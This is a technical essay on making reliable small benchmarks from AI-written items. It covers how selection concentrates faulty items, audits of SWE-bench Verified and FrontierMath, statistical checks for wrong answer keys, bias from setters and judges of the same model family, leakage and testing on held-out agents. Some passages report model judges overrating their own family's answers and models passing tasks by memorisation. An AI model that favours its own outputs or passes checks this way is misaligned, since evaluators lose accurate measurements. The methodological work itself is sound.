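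Wu refused to put the constants in the instructions, because finding them was part of the scientific work. The proposed fix was to name the family of models and to say whether a figure for light meant light falling on the leaf or light absorbed by it. An expert could then work out the rest. Wu's rule is to give just enough context that only one target fits. The post gives no results for the corrected task, so it isn't clear how much of the difficulty came from leaving out the family's name.

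A builder can test any draft question by solving it under each reasonable reading. If the answer changes, the question needs another sentence of context.

Pass rates don't distinguish hard questions from unfair ones. Sung and colleagues contrast the question about Georgia with "Who founded Tbilisi?", which is hard but clear. Both might have the same pass rate, but success rises with skill only on the clear one. Their scoring system also lowers a question's score when skilled people disagree on it, but only by up to a third, because their measure of disagreement can't exceed 0.5.

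### How selection concentrates faults

Suppose a setter writes 1,000 draft questions, and 50 of them have a fault that makes the scorer reject correct answers. The best available model passes 90% of the 950 sound questions, but the scorer marks it wrong on 95% of the faulty ones. If a builder who wants a hard test keeps only the questions that this model fails, 95 sound questions and about 48 faulty ones remain. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about a third.

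The problem gets worse as models improve.

| Sound items the best model passes | Sound items kept | Faulty items kept | Faulty share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 48 | 9% |
| 90% | 95 | 48 | 33% |
| 98% | 19 | 48 | 71% |

A low score for the best model is therefore weak evidence that a new test is hard, unless someone has checked the items.

Selecting items that separate agents does less harm when a fault defeats almost every agent. Suppose the builder has ten agents and keeps items that three to seven of them pass. If each agent has a 5% chance of passing a faulty item, about 1% of the faulty items are kept, or less than one of the 50.

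But agents get mixed results on some faulty questions. If a question has two reasonable readings and each agent has a 50% chance of choosing the one in the answer key, 89% of such questions would fall in the accepted range. If the drafts included 50 of them, about 45 would end up in the test. With 100 sound questions also accepted, 31% of the test would be faulty, almost as much as when selecting for difficulty. Requiring positive discrimination would remove many of these faulty questions, but only if the pool has enough agents to estimate discrimination.

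Even that requirement fails when the stronger agents pass a faulty item for the wrong reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from the company's audit of that software repair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the possibility that the parameter had been added to the software around version 4.1. If newer models have memorised more of this history, the item will separate them from older ones very well, but it will partly be measuring memorisation.

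Faulty items are easier to find because they are concentrated among those the best model failed. A reviewer who reads those 143 items finds about 48 of the 50 faulty ones, with a seventh of the work of reading every draft. Reading only the failures misses items whose scorer accepts wrong work, because the model appears to have solved them.

### Audits of expensive benchmarks

Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In 2026, it audited the 138 of these that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

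They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the description didn't specify. One task asked for a diagram tool to read type hints in Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
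- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a strong model often failed. It means 82 of those problems were faulty, so even if the 362 problems outside that group were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code then examined each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Nobody describes a similar review of the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true figure could be higher.

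The engineers considered tests that let incomplete work pass to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents. Such faults help explain how the best models passed 80.3% of tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task, so we can't assume that agents fail broken tasks.

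Expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The changes affected 19 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier, a slightly smaller share than in the other tiers.

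Faulty questions don't always change how models rank. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news summary of Epoch AI's posts, the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. But Truong and colleagues report that correcting GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-last place to second. Most models do very well on GSM8K, so a few faulty questions can decide their order.

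### Automatic checks on the answer

The easiest check, where the question allows it, is to calculate the answer with a program. This catches mistakes in arithmetic and logic but can't show that the program answers the question as written. The same problem arises in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. In September 2026, Epoch AI announced a set of 68 problems in Lean and had an AI system translate 18 of them into Lean. As Epoch AI points out, a correct proof is useful only if the translated statement matches the original problem. Using a program to compare answers with a stored key offers no better protection, because the key may be wrong.

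The setter can also solve its own item in a fresh session, without its notes. This takes only one or a few extra runs and often exposes a slip in the original solution. However, a setter that has learned something false will probably repeat the error. It may also fill in a missing assumption the same way each time, so the check would not reveal that the question omits it. Deleting every item the setter fails would also remove sound items that are hard. If the setter can solve only 60% of its sound items without notes, 40% of them would be lost. It is better to send the failed items to a reviewer.

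Other models can catch mistakes that the setter repeats. If several of them agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong. If five models were each wrong on 20% of items and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on only 0.03% of items. If they always erred on the same items, that figure would be 20%. Real models fall in between because many share training data and methods.

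Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested a version of this check on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using 114 models. They ranked the items by how often the ten strongest models' answers differed from the answer key. Of the 200 items ranked highest, 91.5% had a wrong key.

A model can also review a question directly, given the answer key and some sample answers. When Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review the 100 GSM8K questions, 98% of the questions it flagged were faulty. These questions were easy for o1, and the figure doesn't measure how many faults it missed. A reviewing model may also share the setter's biases.

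The instructions for reviewing questions need to be narrow, because a broad review can flag too many questions to help someone decide which to repair first. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that uses models to check for leaked questions, shortcuts and poor writing, flagged 84% of the MMLU questions it examined. The flagged questions were about as difficult as the others.

### Finding faults in the response matrix

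Once a builder has a response matrix, it takes almost no extra work to look for items that weaker agents pass and stronger agents fail. Truong and colleagues start from the Rasch model, in which better agents are more likely to solve every item. Any two items should then be positively correlated across agents, so an item that tends to correlate negatively with the rest is suspect. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and confirmed faults in up to 84% of them. An item can also be suspect because it needs an unusual skill, which might be the case for q7 in the matrix of agents A to D.

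On GSM8K, the researchers compared several such signals with an earlier list of 88 faulty questions. No single signal identified all 88, but their expert found 16 faulty questions that were not on the list.

Land and Bikel use a version of item response theory with two extra parameters. One, c, is the chance that a very weak agent gives the answer in the key. The other, d, is the chance that a very strong agent does:

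P(matches key) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

One way to check for a wrong answer key is to fit each item with d = 1 and again with d = 0, then compare how well the two curves fit the results. With d = 0, stronger agents are less likely to match the key. For example, if c = 0.5, a = 1 and b = 0, an agent with ability −2 matches the key 44% of the time and an agent with ability 2 matches it 6% of the time. If the d = 0 curve fits better, the key is probably wrong.

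The method flagged 874 items. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong answer key, which was modestly better than the result from counting the mistakes of the ten strongest models. Land and Bikel measured success against labels from GPT-5.4, which read other models' arguments for and against each key. A mistake shared by most strong models could therefore make the method look more accurate than it is.

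The advantage over simple counting disappears in a small pool. The table shows the share of the 100 most suspicious items that had a wrong answer key.

| Models in the pool | Comparing the two curves | Counting mistakes by the ten strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Few builders can run that many agents on a new draft, and with 15 or fewer agents, counting works as well and is much simpler. The pool also needs some weak agents for contrast. Items that every agent fails add no information to the fitted model, so Land and Bikel removed 27 such items before fitting and inspected them by hand.

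Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, used fewer models but ran each one 20 times on every item. They ranked six models by overall performance and flagged an item if a stronger model succeeded on it so much less often than a weaker one that chance was an unlikely explanation. They repeated this with three different groups of six. The method flagged 4% to 8% of the items in MATH but 48% to 58% of those in GPQA. On GSM8K, the figure ranged from 4% to 28% depending on the group.

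It is unlikely that half of GPQA is faulty. Land and Bikel flagged only six of the 165 questions they used from it, and suspect that the strong models chose the same plausible wrong answer on those six. Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck on each model's answers, but six models may still have unusual strengths and weaknesses. Hu and colleagues therefore treat a flag as a reason to review a question, not as proof that it is faulty.

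Land and Bikel also read many of the flagged items to see what had gone wrong. The most common cause was a mechanical rule for deciding which answer was correct. One benchmark paired a short correct answer with a detailed one that had an error inserted. When the error was trivial, the detailed answer could still be the better one. An AI setter that creates wrong options by corrupting right ones can repeat this mistake hundreds of times.

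### How many items an expert should review

Expert review is the most expensive check, so builders often have experts look at a random sample. If a share f of the items is faulty, the chance that n random items are all sound is (1 − f)^n. To be 95% confident that the fault rate is below f, a reviewer who finds no faults needs a sample large enough that

(1 − f)^n ≤ 0.05

For small f, this is about 3/f items. A reviewer who does find faults needs a larger sample for the same limit.

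| Faults found | Items needed for a limit of 10% | 5% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 149 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 236 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 313 |

The builder should fix the sample size in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the limit unreliable. The sample must also come from the items that remain after selection. In the example with 1,000 drafts, about 5% of the drafts were faulty but a third of the finished test was, so a sample of the drafts would have understated the test's fault rate.

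Checking only a sample of the items saves little work when a test is small. To be 95% confident that a 50-item test has fewer than three faulty items, a reviewer has to check 31 of them and find no faults. If the reviewer checks the other 19 too, the builder can repair every fault the reviewer can find.

The table assumes that reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only half, finding none in 59 items limits the true rate to about 10%, not 5%. FrontierMath suggests that reviewers can miss far more, since they noticed only about one fault in eight if its early sample had the same fault rate as the collection that Epoch AI corrected in 2026. This comparison is rough, because the collection had changed since 2024 and the two reviews may have counted different things as errors. A builder can estimate how many faults reviewers miss by mixing in items with known faults, such as an altered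 answer key or a deleted condition.

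## Checking for bias from the setter and the solver pool

A question can be clear, solvable and correctly scored and still favor one agent over another of equal ability. Reviewers rarely notice this bias because no single question looks wrong. It appears only when someone compares which agents do well on which questions.

### Setters that favour their own family

A model tends to write questions about subjects it handles well, in its own phrasing, so models from the same family may answer them correctly more often than other agents do. Detecting this bias takes at least two setters. For example, models X and Y could both answer a set written by X's family and a set written by Y's family.

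| Model | Score on the set by X's family | Score on the set by Y's family |
|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 60 |
| Y | 60 | 62 |

X leads by 10 points on the first set and trails by 2 on the second. A builder with only the first set would report a clear win for X. Statisticians call the 12-point difference between the two leads an interaction. Making one set harder by the same amount for both models would not change the lead.

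The 12 points are X's gain from being tested on its own family's set plus Y's gain from being tested on its own family's set, but the four scores don't show how much each model gained. If each gained 6 points, X is really 4 points better. If X gained all 12, Y is really 2 points better, and if Y gained all 12, X is really 10 points better. A third set from an unrelated family would help to show how the gain is split.

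The comparison also needs many items. With 50 per set, the standard error of the interaction is about 14 points, which is larger than the effect. Detecting a true 12-point interaction 80% of the time takes about 500 items per set, or fewer if the two models tend to fail on the same items. The test is therefore best run before the builder cuts a large collection of drafts down to 50.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured this bias for seven models. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, then compared this ratio on the model's own questions and on a human-written benchmark. On average, the ratio was 0.10 higher on the model's own questions in mathematics and 0.06 higher in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, these differences are about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

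To find the cause, they changed one thing at a time. In mathematics, a model's ratio rose by 0.092 when it wrote the answer key for human questions, by 0.025 when it chose the questions and another model reworded and answered them, and by 0.021 when it reworded human questions. Most of the bias therefore came from wrong answer keys, since a model that repeats its own mistake gets credit for it. These setters had the wrong key for about 12% of their questions. With correct keys, the remaining advantage in mathematics would be under 3 points at 60% accuracy, but this figure is rough because the three effects add up to more than the total.

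The advantage can be harder to remove when the setter writes poorly. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated the texts into English, and an independent program scored the translations. Each model's average rank, out of three, was 0.09 to 0.24 places better on its own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the texts also scored the translations, the gap grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and every model ranked itself first.

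Each model's texts resembled one another even though the prompt specified varied topics, lengths and styles. About 22% of Gemini's texts got stuck repeating phrases, and models translated their own garbled texts better than other models did. This is less likely in English, where models write more varied text.

In the *BenchBench* experiment on computer science in English, six of eight model families scored between 0.2 and 2.6 points higher on items by their own family than on other items. The other two scored lower on their own items, Qwen by 3.1 points and Claude by 9.1 points.

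The researchers warn that a family may simply write harder questions. Comparing the average scores on each setter's questions gives a rough correction for this. The whole panel scored about 4 points lower on Qwen's questions than on the others, so Qwen's deficit on its own questions becomes an advantage of about 1 point. Claude's questions were about 3 points harder, which still leaves Claude with a deficit of roughly 6 points. A builder therefore can't assume that a setter helps its own family, or correct for such an effect by subtracting a standard amount.

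### Judges that favour their own family

Open-ended answers need a judge, usually another model. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the small model Gemma-4B overrated itself by nearly 11 points on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. Llama models showed no strong self-preference, and bias was comparatively low on criteria that are easier to verify, such as following instructions.

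Some judges are biased against their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes a test of 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's, and three were nearly neutral.

A judge can also seem biased because its cases were easier or harder to judge. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a test of models that judge agents' work, one judge was 9.1 points more accurate on its own attempts than on others', and another was 15.7 points less accurate. The researchers attribute these gaps mainly to how hard the attempts were to judge. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds no detectable preference among models for their own text over other models' text. It also cites evidence that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. But in one experiment it cites, with four open-weight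 model families, answers from the judge's own family scored 3.4 to 8.4 points higher, even though no judge scored its own output.

The two-setter comparison extends to any number of judges. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, fitted a regression with one term for each judge's strictness, one for each model's quality, and one for cases in which the judge and the model came from the same family. The last term showed modest leniency toward same-family models among Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. A builder could use the same regression for setters.

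A simpler remedy is never to let a judge score its own family. When *CoEval* (2026) removed judges from the same company as the model under test, no ranking changed and no score moved by more than 0.016. This remedy requires judges from several companies. It can also introduce a small bias, because a lenient judge then raises the scores of every family except its own.

### Items kept because certain models fail them

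Many builders keep the questions that a strong model fails. Suppose models M and N each solve 700 of 1,000 draft questions, and 180 questions defeat both. If the builder keeps the 300 questions that M failed, M scores zero and N scores 40%, although they are equally good.

Running M again only partly solves this. If the two models failed on different items only by chance, M would also solve about 40% of the kept items on a second run. But if M has lasting weaknesses that N lacks, it will solve fewer, because the builder kept items that expose M's weaknesses and left out items that expose N's.

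Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this with 18 language models, all tiny by current standards. They used each model in turn as a filter, removing the questions that simple classifiers could answer from that model's internal representations. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

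The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. A model usually fell several places, and never rose, when it was tested on questions filtered with its own pretrained version. The filtered scores were so close together that some reordering was inevitable, but noise alone should have moved some models up.

Having people write the questions doesn't prevent this bias if they write them to fool one model. For the ANLI dataset, people wrote questions to fool a particular model, which was RoBERTa-Large in the last two rounds. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored at about chance. They recommend evaluating a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model used to build it.

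More recent results are partly reassuring. In the AutoBenchmark experiments, Li and colleagues selected tasks on which Muse Spark did badly. On the benchmark about replies to reviewers, replacing one sentence of direction with detailed instructions lowered the held-out Nemotron's score about as much as Muse Spark's, so the tasks weren't hard only for the models used to select them. The score of Claude Opus 5, which was also held out, fell less than half as much. Opus 5 may be the better model, or it may have benefited because the tasks weren't selected for being ones it did badly on. These scores can't distinguish the two explanations.

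A pool with many related models causes a similar problem even if the builder selects for separation instead of difficulty. Suppose six of ten agents are versions of the same model, and an item depends on some quirk of their training, so all six solve it and the other four fail. The pass rate is 60%, so Ndzomga's filter keeps the item, and p(1 − p) is close to its maximum. If the pool included only one of the six versions, the pass rate would be 20% and the filter would reject the item.

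Test researchers say an item shows differential item functioning when it behaves differently for groups of equal ability (*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, 2025). Zheng and Yang looked for such items in five benchmarks, using five families of open models (*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, 2026). They removed the half of the items that varied most between families, while preserving the mix of topics and difficulty. They used half of the models to choose which items to remove and ranked the other half, and no owner had models in both halves.

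The overall rankings barely changed, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.90, but the order of closely matched models was less stable. The table covers pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Pairs reversed after removing family-sensitive items | Pairs reversed in random subsets of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47% | 19% |
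| BIG-Bench Hard | 42% | 25% |
| MMLU | 41% | 16% |
| HellaSwag | 31% | 11% |
| WinoGrande | 34% | 35% |

No family gained consistently across the benchmarks. Pairs of models within a family also reversed order more often than in random subsets, by about 10 percentage points on the first four benchmarks, so differences between families explain only part of the effect. Still, a lead of less than one point between families is weak evidence of which model is better if half the items could have reversed it.

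Extreme cases are rare in an ordinary benchmark. *RankLLM* (2026) reports that, in a pool of 30 models, a single model family accounted for almost all the failures on only 246 of 35,550 questions (0.69%). None of these were among the 1,000 hardest. But 246 questions could fill almost five 50-item tests, and a program that searches for questions that separate agents may tend to select them.

### Errors that the setter, solvers and judge share

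A setter, several solvers and a judge may all agree on a wrong answer, because models' errors are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they share a developer or base architecture, and also if they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise reports that models' errors become more similar as the models improve, even after adjusting for the agreement that high accuracy alone produces.

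Some of this similarity is harmless. A wrong answer can be nearly right, and good models may prefer it for sensible reasons. But adding judges can't remove an error they all share. Suppose every judge is wrong about the same 5% of answers, and each makes independent mistakes on 5% of the rest. A majority of three judges is wrong about 5.7% of the time, and using nine judges lowers that only to 5.0%.

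Shared blind spots also affect which questions end up in the test. An AI setter is unlikely to write a question about a problem it doesn't detect. If a person adds such a question and every agent fails it, an algorithm that selects questions by how well they separate agents will remove it. That makes sense for ranking the current pool, but the finished test then won't show that all the agents have the same weakness.

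The remedy has to come from outside the models, from a program that calculates the answer, a measurement, or an expert. Switching to a setter from another company helps only partly, because companies train on much of the same text.

### Construct validity

A test's construct is the ability it is supposed to measure, such as bookkeeping or diagnosing software faults. The test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect that ability. Its validity is lower if it omits an important part of the ability or gives credit for something else.

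Optimising for separation can cause both failures. Suppose ten items in a 50-item bookkeeping test require an unusual date format, which half the agents always use and half never do. Agent A gets 70% of the other 40 items right but fails the ten format items, so it scores 28. Agent B gets only 60% of the other items right but passes the format items, so it scores 34 and ranks above Agent A, even though Agent A is better at bookkeeping.

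The usual statistics won't reveal this problem. The same half of the solver pool passes all ten format items, so the items look highly discriminating. They also dominate the total score, so another item with the same format trap would look even better. A setter that repeatedly revises a test in response to these statistics could turn it into a test of date formats.

The choice of topics can also decide which of two similar models wins a small test. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* compares two models that were only seven correct answers apart on 5,761 items. One did better at putting adjectives in order, and the other at logical deduction with three objects. The study also estimates how each model's accuracy depends on which answer option is correct. Shuffling the options is a simple way to limit this effect.

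Items on which model families differ should sometimes stay in the test. If a test is supposed to cover Chinese law, the score should include one family's greater knowledge of it, but not an advantage that comes only from its models preferring a certain answer format. The response matrix looks the same in both cases, so someone has to decide by comparing the item with a written definition of the construct. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* criticizes many benchmarks for lacking a clear definition.

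AutoBenchmark made construct validity one of its five review criteria. In the run without human direction, the solver, Muse Spark, scored 100 on each of the first three drafts, although the first failed all five criteria and the third failed only two. The solver's scores therefore did not show the setter's progress.

A builder can also test directly whether format affects the results by rewriting a sample of items in another format. If the agents' ranking changes by more than chance would explain, the test is partly measuring format.

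### Leakage of small sets

Once a test is published, a company may train a model on it, deliberately or by collecting text from the web. Memorised answers distort scores more on a small test. Suppose a model would normally solve 60% of the items but has memorised the answers to ten of them. On average, it gains four correct answers, which adds 8 percentage points to its score on a 50-item test and less than a tenth of a point on a 5,000-item benchmark. The gain is larger if the builder chose items that the model usually fails.

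Newly written questions can reveal that a model saw older benchmarks in training. In the *Silencer* experiments, some models did worse, relative to the reference group, on almost every AI-written set than on the human-written benchmarks, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to such leakage. Such leakage also complicates their measure of self-bias, which treats the human-written benchmark as neutral.

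Keeping the items private slows leakage but doesn't stop it. When a model runs on its developer's servers, every use of the test sends the questions to that developer. A setter that runs on a company's servers also exposes its drafts to that company, which matters if the company's agents will later take the test. Builders who can't accept this need models they can run themselves, or a contract that forbids the company from keeping the questions.

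Replacing the items regularly is a stronger defence, and cheap AI-written drafts make it more practical. But each new version needs checking, and the builder has to show that old and new scores are comparable. This usually requires running a few agents on both versions, which adds to the cost.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main benefit | What it leaves unsolved | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
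| Setters from several families | Dilutes each family's advantage | Errors that all models share | More faults to check if some setters are weaker |
| Leaving out items by an agent's own family | Removes own-family advantage | Bias from the solver pool | Fewer items per agent |
| Equal weight for each family in the pool | Makes family quirks less likely to pass selection | Bias from the setter | Less data for estimating item parameters |
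| Fixed quotas for topics and formats | Limits drift | A poor choice of quotas | Weaker separation |
| Private items | Slows leakage | Bias in the items themselves | Outsiders can't check them |
| Human authors for part of the set | Covers some blind spots of models | Leakage after publication | Experts' time |

Using several setters has the best experimental support. For mathematics, Yuan and colleagues first had the setters share topic lists, reword each other's questions and recheck the answer keys. This reduced self-bias only from 0.12 to 0.10. Mixing questions from several setters then cut it to 0.02, and giving more weight to setters whose results agreed with the mixture cut it further, to 0.014. The whole procedure used about 30% more tokens, and the correlation with scores on the human-written benchmark rose from 0.79 to 0.94.

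Much of this improvement comes from dilution. If three families each write a third of the test and each has a 6-point advantage on its own items, each gains 2 points overall. That puts the three on equal terms but leaves an agent from a fourth family 2 points behind. Someone comparing only two or three families can avoid this bias by choosing a setter from another family, although the best available setter may belong to one of those being compared.

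Leaving out the items written by an agent's own family removes the advantage completely, but it makes plain percentages misleading. Suppose three setters write equally long sets, and three equally good agents, one from each setter's family, would each score 50% on the first set, 60% on the second and 70% on the third. The agent whose family wrote the hardest set skips it and scores 65%, while the agent whose family wrote the easiest set scores 55%. The Rasch model can correct for this. Leaving out items also reduces precision, because if four setters write 25 items each, agents from two different setters' families have only 50 items in common.

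Quotas have to apply to the finished test. In *BenchBench*, setters wrote extra items to fill gaps in their quotas, but later quality checks removed 20% of the items labelled hardest and only 4% of those labelled easiest. A builder who sets quotas only for the drafts may end up with an easier and narrower test than planned.

Human-written items are the most expensive, and 20 of them are too few to measure the setter's bias, because the difference between two agents' scores on 20 items has a standard error of about 15 points. They are more useful for covering subjects that the AI setters avoided or misunderstood. The people who write them should work from the definition of the construct, without seeing which questions a particular model fails, or they may repeat the problem with ANLI.

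## Testing the set on agents it was not built with

A builder chooses items based on how the solver pool did on them, so the finished set nearly always appears to separate those solvers well. Some of that separation is luck. Suppose two equally good agents each solve any item half the time. In one run of 1,000 items, the first agent will solve about 250 that the second fails. On a test made of those 250 items, the first agent scores 100% and the second scores 0%. If both agents take the test again, each will score about 50%.

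A larger pool weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose an old leaderboard has convinced the builder that five of ten equally good agents are better than the rest. On about 55 of the 1,000 items, those five will by chance give at least three more correct answers in total than the other five. On a test made of these items, the favoured agents average 82% and the others 18%, but on a fresh run all ten average 50%.

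Selection also exaggerates real differences. If one agent solves 60% of 1,000 items and another solves 40%, with luck deciding which ones, the first will solve about 360 items that the second fails. On those items, the first agent again leads by 100 points, but a fresh run of both agents shows the true lead of about 20.

Rerunning the same agents on the set removes the effect of luck in their original answers, but not of their lasting quirks. Testing them on new items from the same source would show whether an agent's lead extends beyond the set. Testing held-out agents on the set shows whether it can rank agents other than those it was built with.

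### New models, new software and later dates

Ndzomga tested reduced task sets in five ways. In each, he set some agents aside, chose tasks using the others, and then scored those he had set aside. The table gives averages over seven or eight benchmarks. R² measures how well the small set predicts scores on the full benchmark. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score.

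| Agents set aside | rho, best rule | rho, average rule | R², best rule | R², average rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| One at a time, all with the same surrounding software | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Each new agent, in order of submission | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| All agents with one kind of software | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| A random fifth | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

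The rankings held up much better than the score predictions. Ndzomga's explanation is that if new software adds ten points to every model's score, the predicted scores are wrong but the order stays the same. Software doesn't affect every model equally, though. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI found that switching software moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Differences like that can easily reverse the order of two models that are a few points apart.

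The "best rule" columns use whichever selection rule turned out best on each benchmark, which a builder can't know beforehand. Choosing a rule that fits the pool closely is risky. One rule repeatedly added the task that most improved score predictions for the pool. With 101 agents on Terminal-Bench, it gave the best rankings of any rule, with a rho of 0.99. With 22 agents on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, its rho was only 0.61, compared with 0.81 for random tasks and 0.92 for the plain filter on pass rates. Keeping the hardest tasks was a worse choice overall, with an average rho of 0.64 across all eight benchmarks.

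All these correlations are somewhat inflated, because the full score includes the tasks in the small set, and both scores come from the same runs. If every agent were equally good and scores differed only by chance, the score on a random 39 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks would still have a correlation of about √(39/89), or 0.66, with the full score. A stricter test would compare scores on the small set with scores on the remaining tasks, or with scores from a new run of the whole benchmark.

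The test by date also doesn't show how long a fixed set of tasks would last, because Ndzomga chose the tasks again each time an agent arrived. Terminal-Bench had 50 agents at its launch in October 2025 and gained 51 more over the next three and a half months, which brought in 17 kinds of software that none of the first 50 had used. The filter on pass rates ranked the new agents well (a rho of 0.975), but Ndzomga saw the quality of the selection decline as the agents changed.

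Model families can matter more than dates. Hu and colleagues, whose method flags items on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones, also used their results to choose 100-item sets. They chose some sets using six Qwen3 models and others using a mix of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models, then judged every set by how well it separated the six Qwen3 models. In the table, 1 means that the gaps between neighbouring models add up to the same total as on the full benchmark.

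| Benchmark | Random items | Chosen with the mixed group | Chosen with the Qwen3 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.99 | 1.53 | 2.90 |
| PopQA | 1.00 | 3.28 | 6.06 |
| TriviaQA | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.68 |

The sets chosen with other models still separated the Qwen3 models, but the gain over random items was between a tenth and a half as large as when the Qwen3 models were used to choose the set. A builder who looked only at the last column would badly overestimate how well the set separates new agents.

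The rankings mostly still agreed after the change of models, except on MATH, a set of competition problems. There, Kendall's tau was 1.00 for the test set chosen with the Qwen3 models, 0.75 for one chosen with older Qwen2.5 models and 0.72 for one chosen with the mixed group. Six models make 15 pairs, so a tau of 0.72 means that about two pairs were in the wrong order. The measure of separation still stayed above 1, because it adds up only the rises from one model to the next. If three models should score in increasing order but score 50, 90 and 60, the measure includes the rise of 40 but not the drop of 30. A builder who reports separation on new agents should therefore report their order too.

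### Agents stronger than the pool

People usually want to test new agents because they may be better than the old ones, but many studies of item selection don't cover better agents. For example, the 2026 paper *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* draws its past models from ten equal bands across the whole range of scores, so its results apply to agents within that range.

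Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of estimating a model's full score from a small set of items, on 19 benchmarks with at least 84 models each. In one experiment, they drew the past and new models at random from the same pool. In the other, they tested stronger models directly by using the weakest half as the past models and the top 30% as the new ones. The table shows the average error in percentage points for six of the methods.

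| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items and a regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets and a regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| *Anchor Points* (weighted clusters) | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* (combined estimate) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
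| Random items with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The two methods that did best on models similar to those they learned from had almost three times the error of a plain average on stronger models. Using 200 items instead of 50 hardly helped, so the errors aren't mainly due to a small sample. A likely cause is that this kind of regression pulls its predictions towards the scores of the models it learned from, which were all weak.

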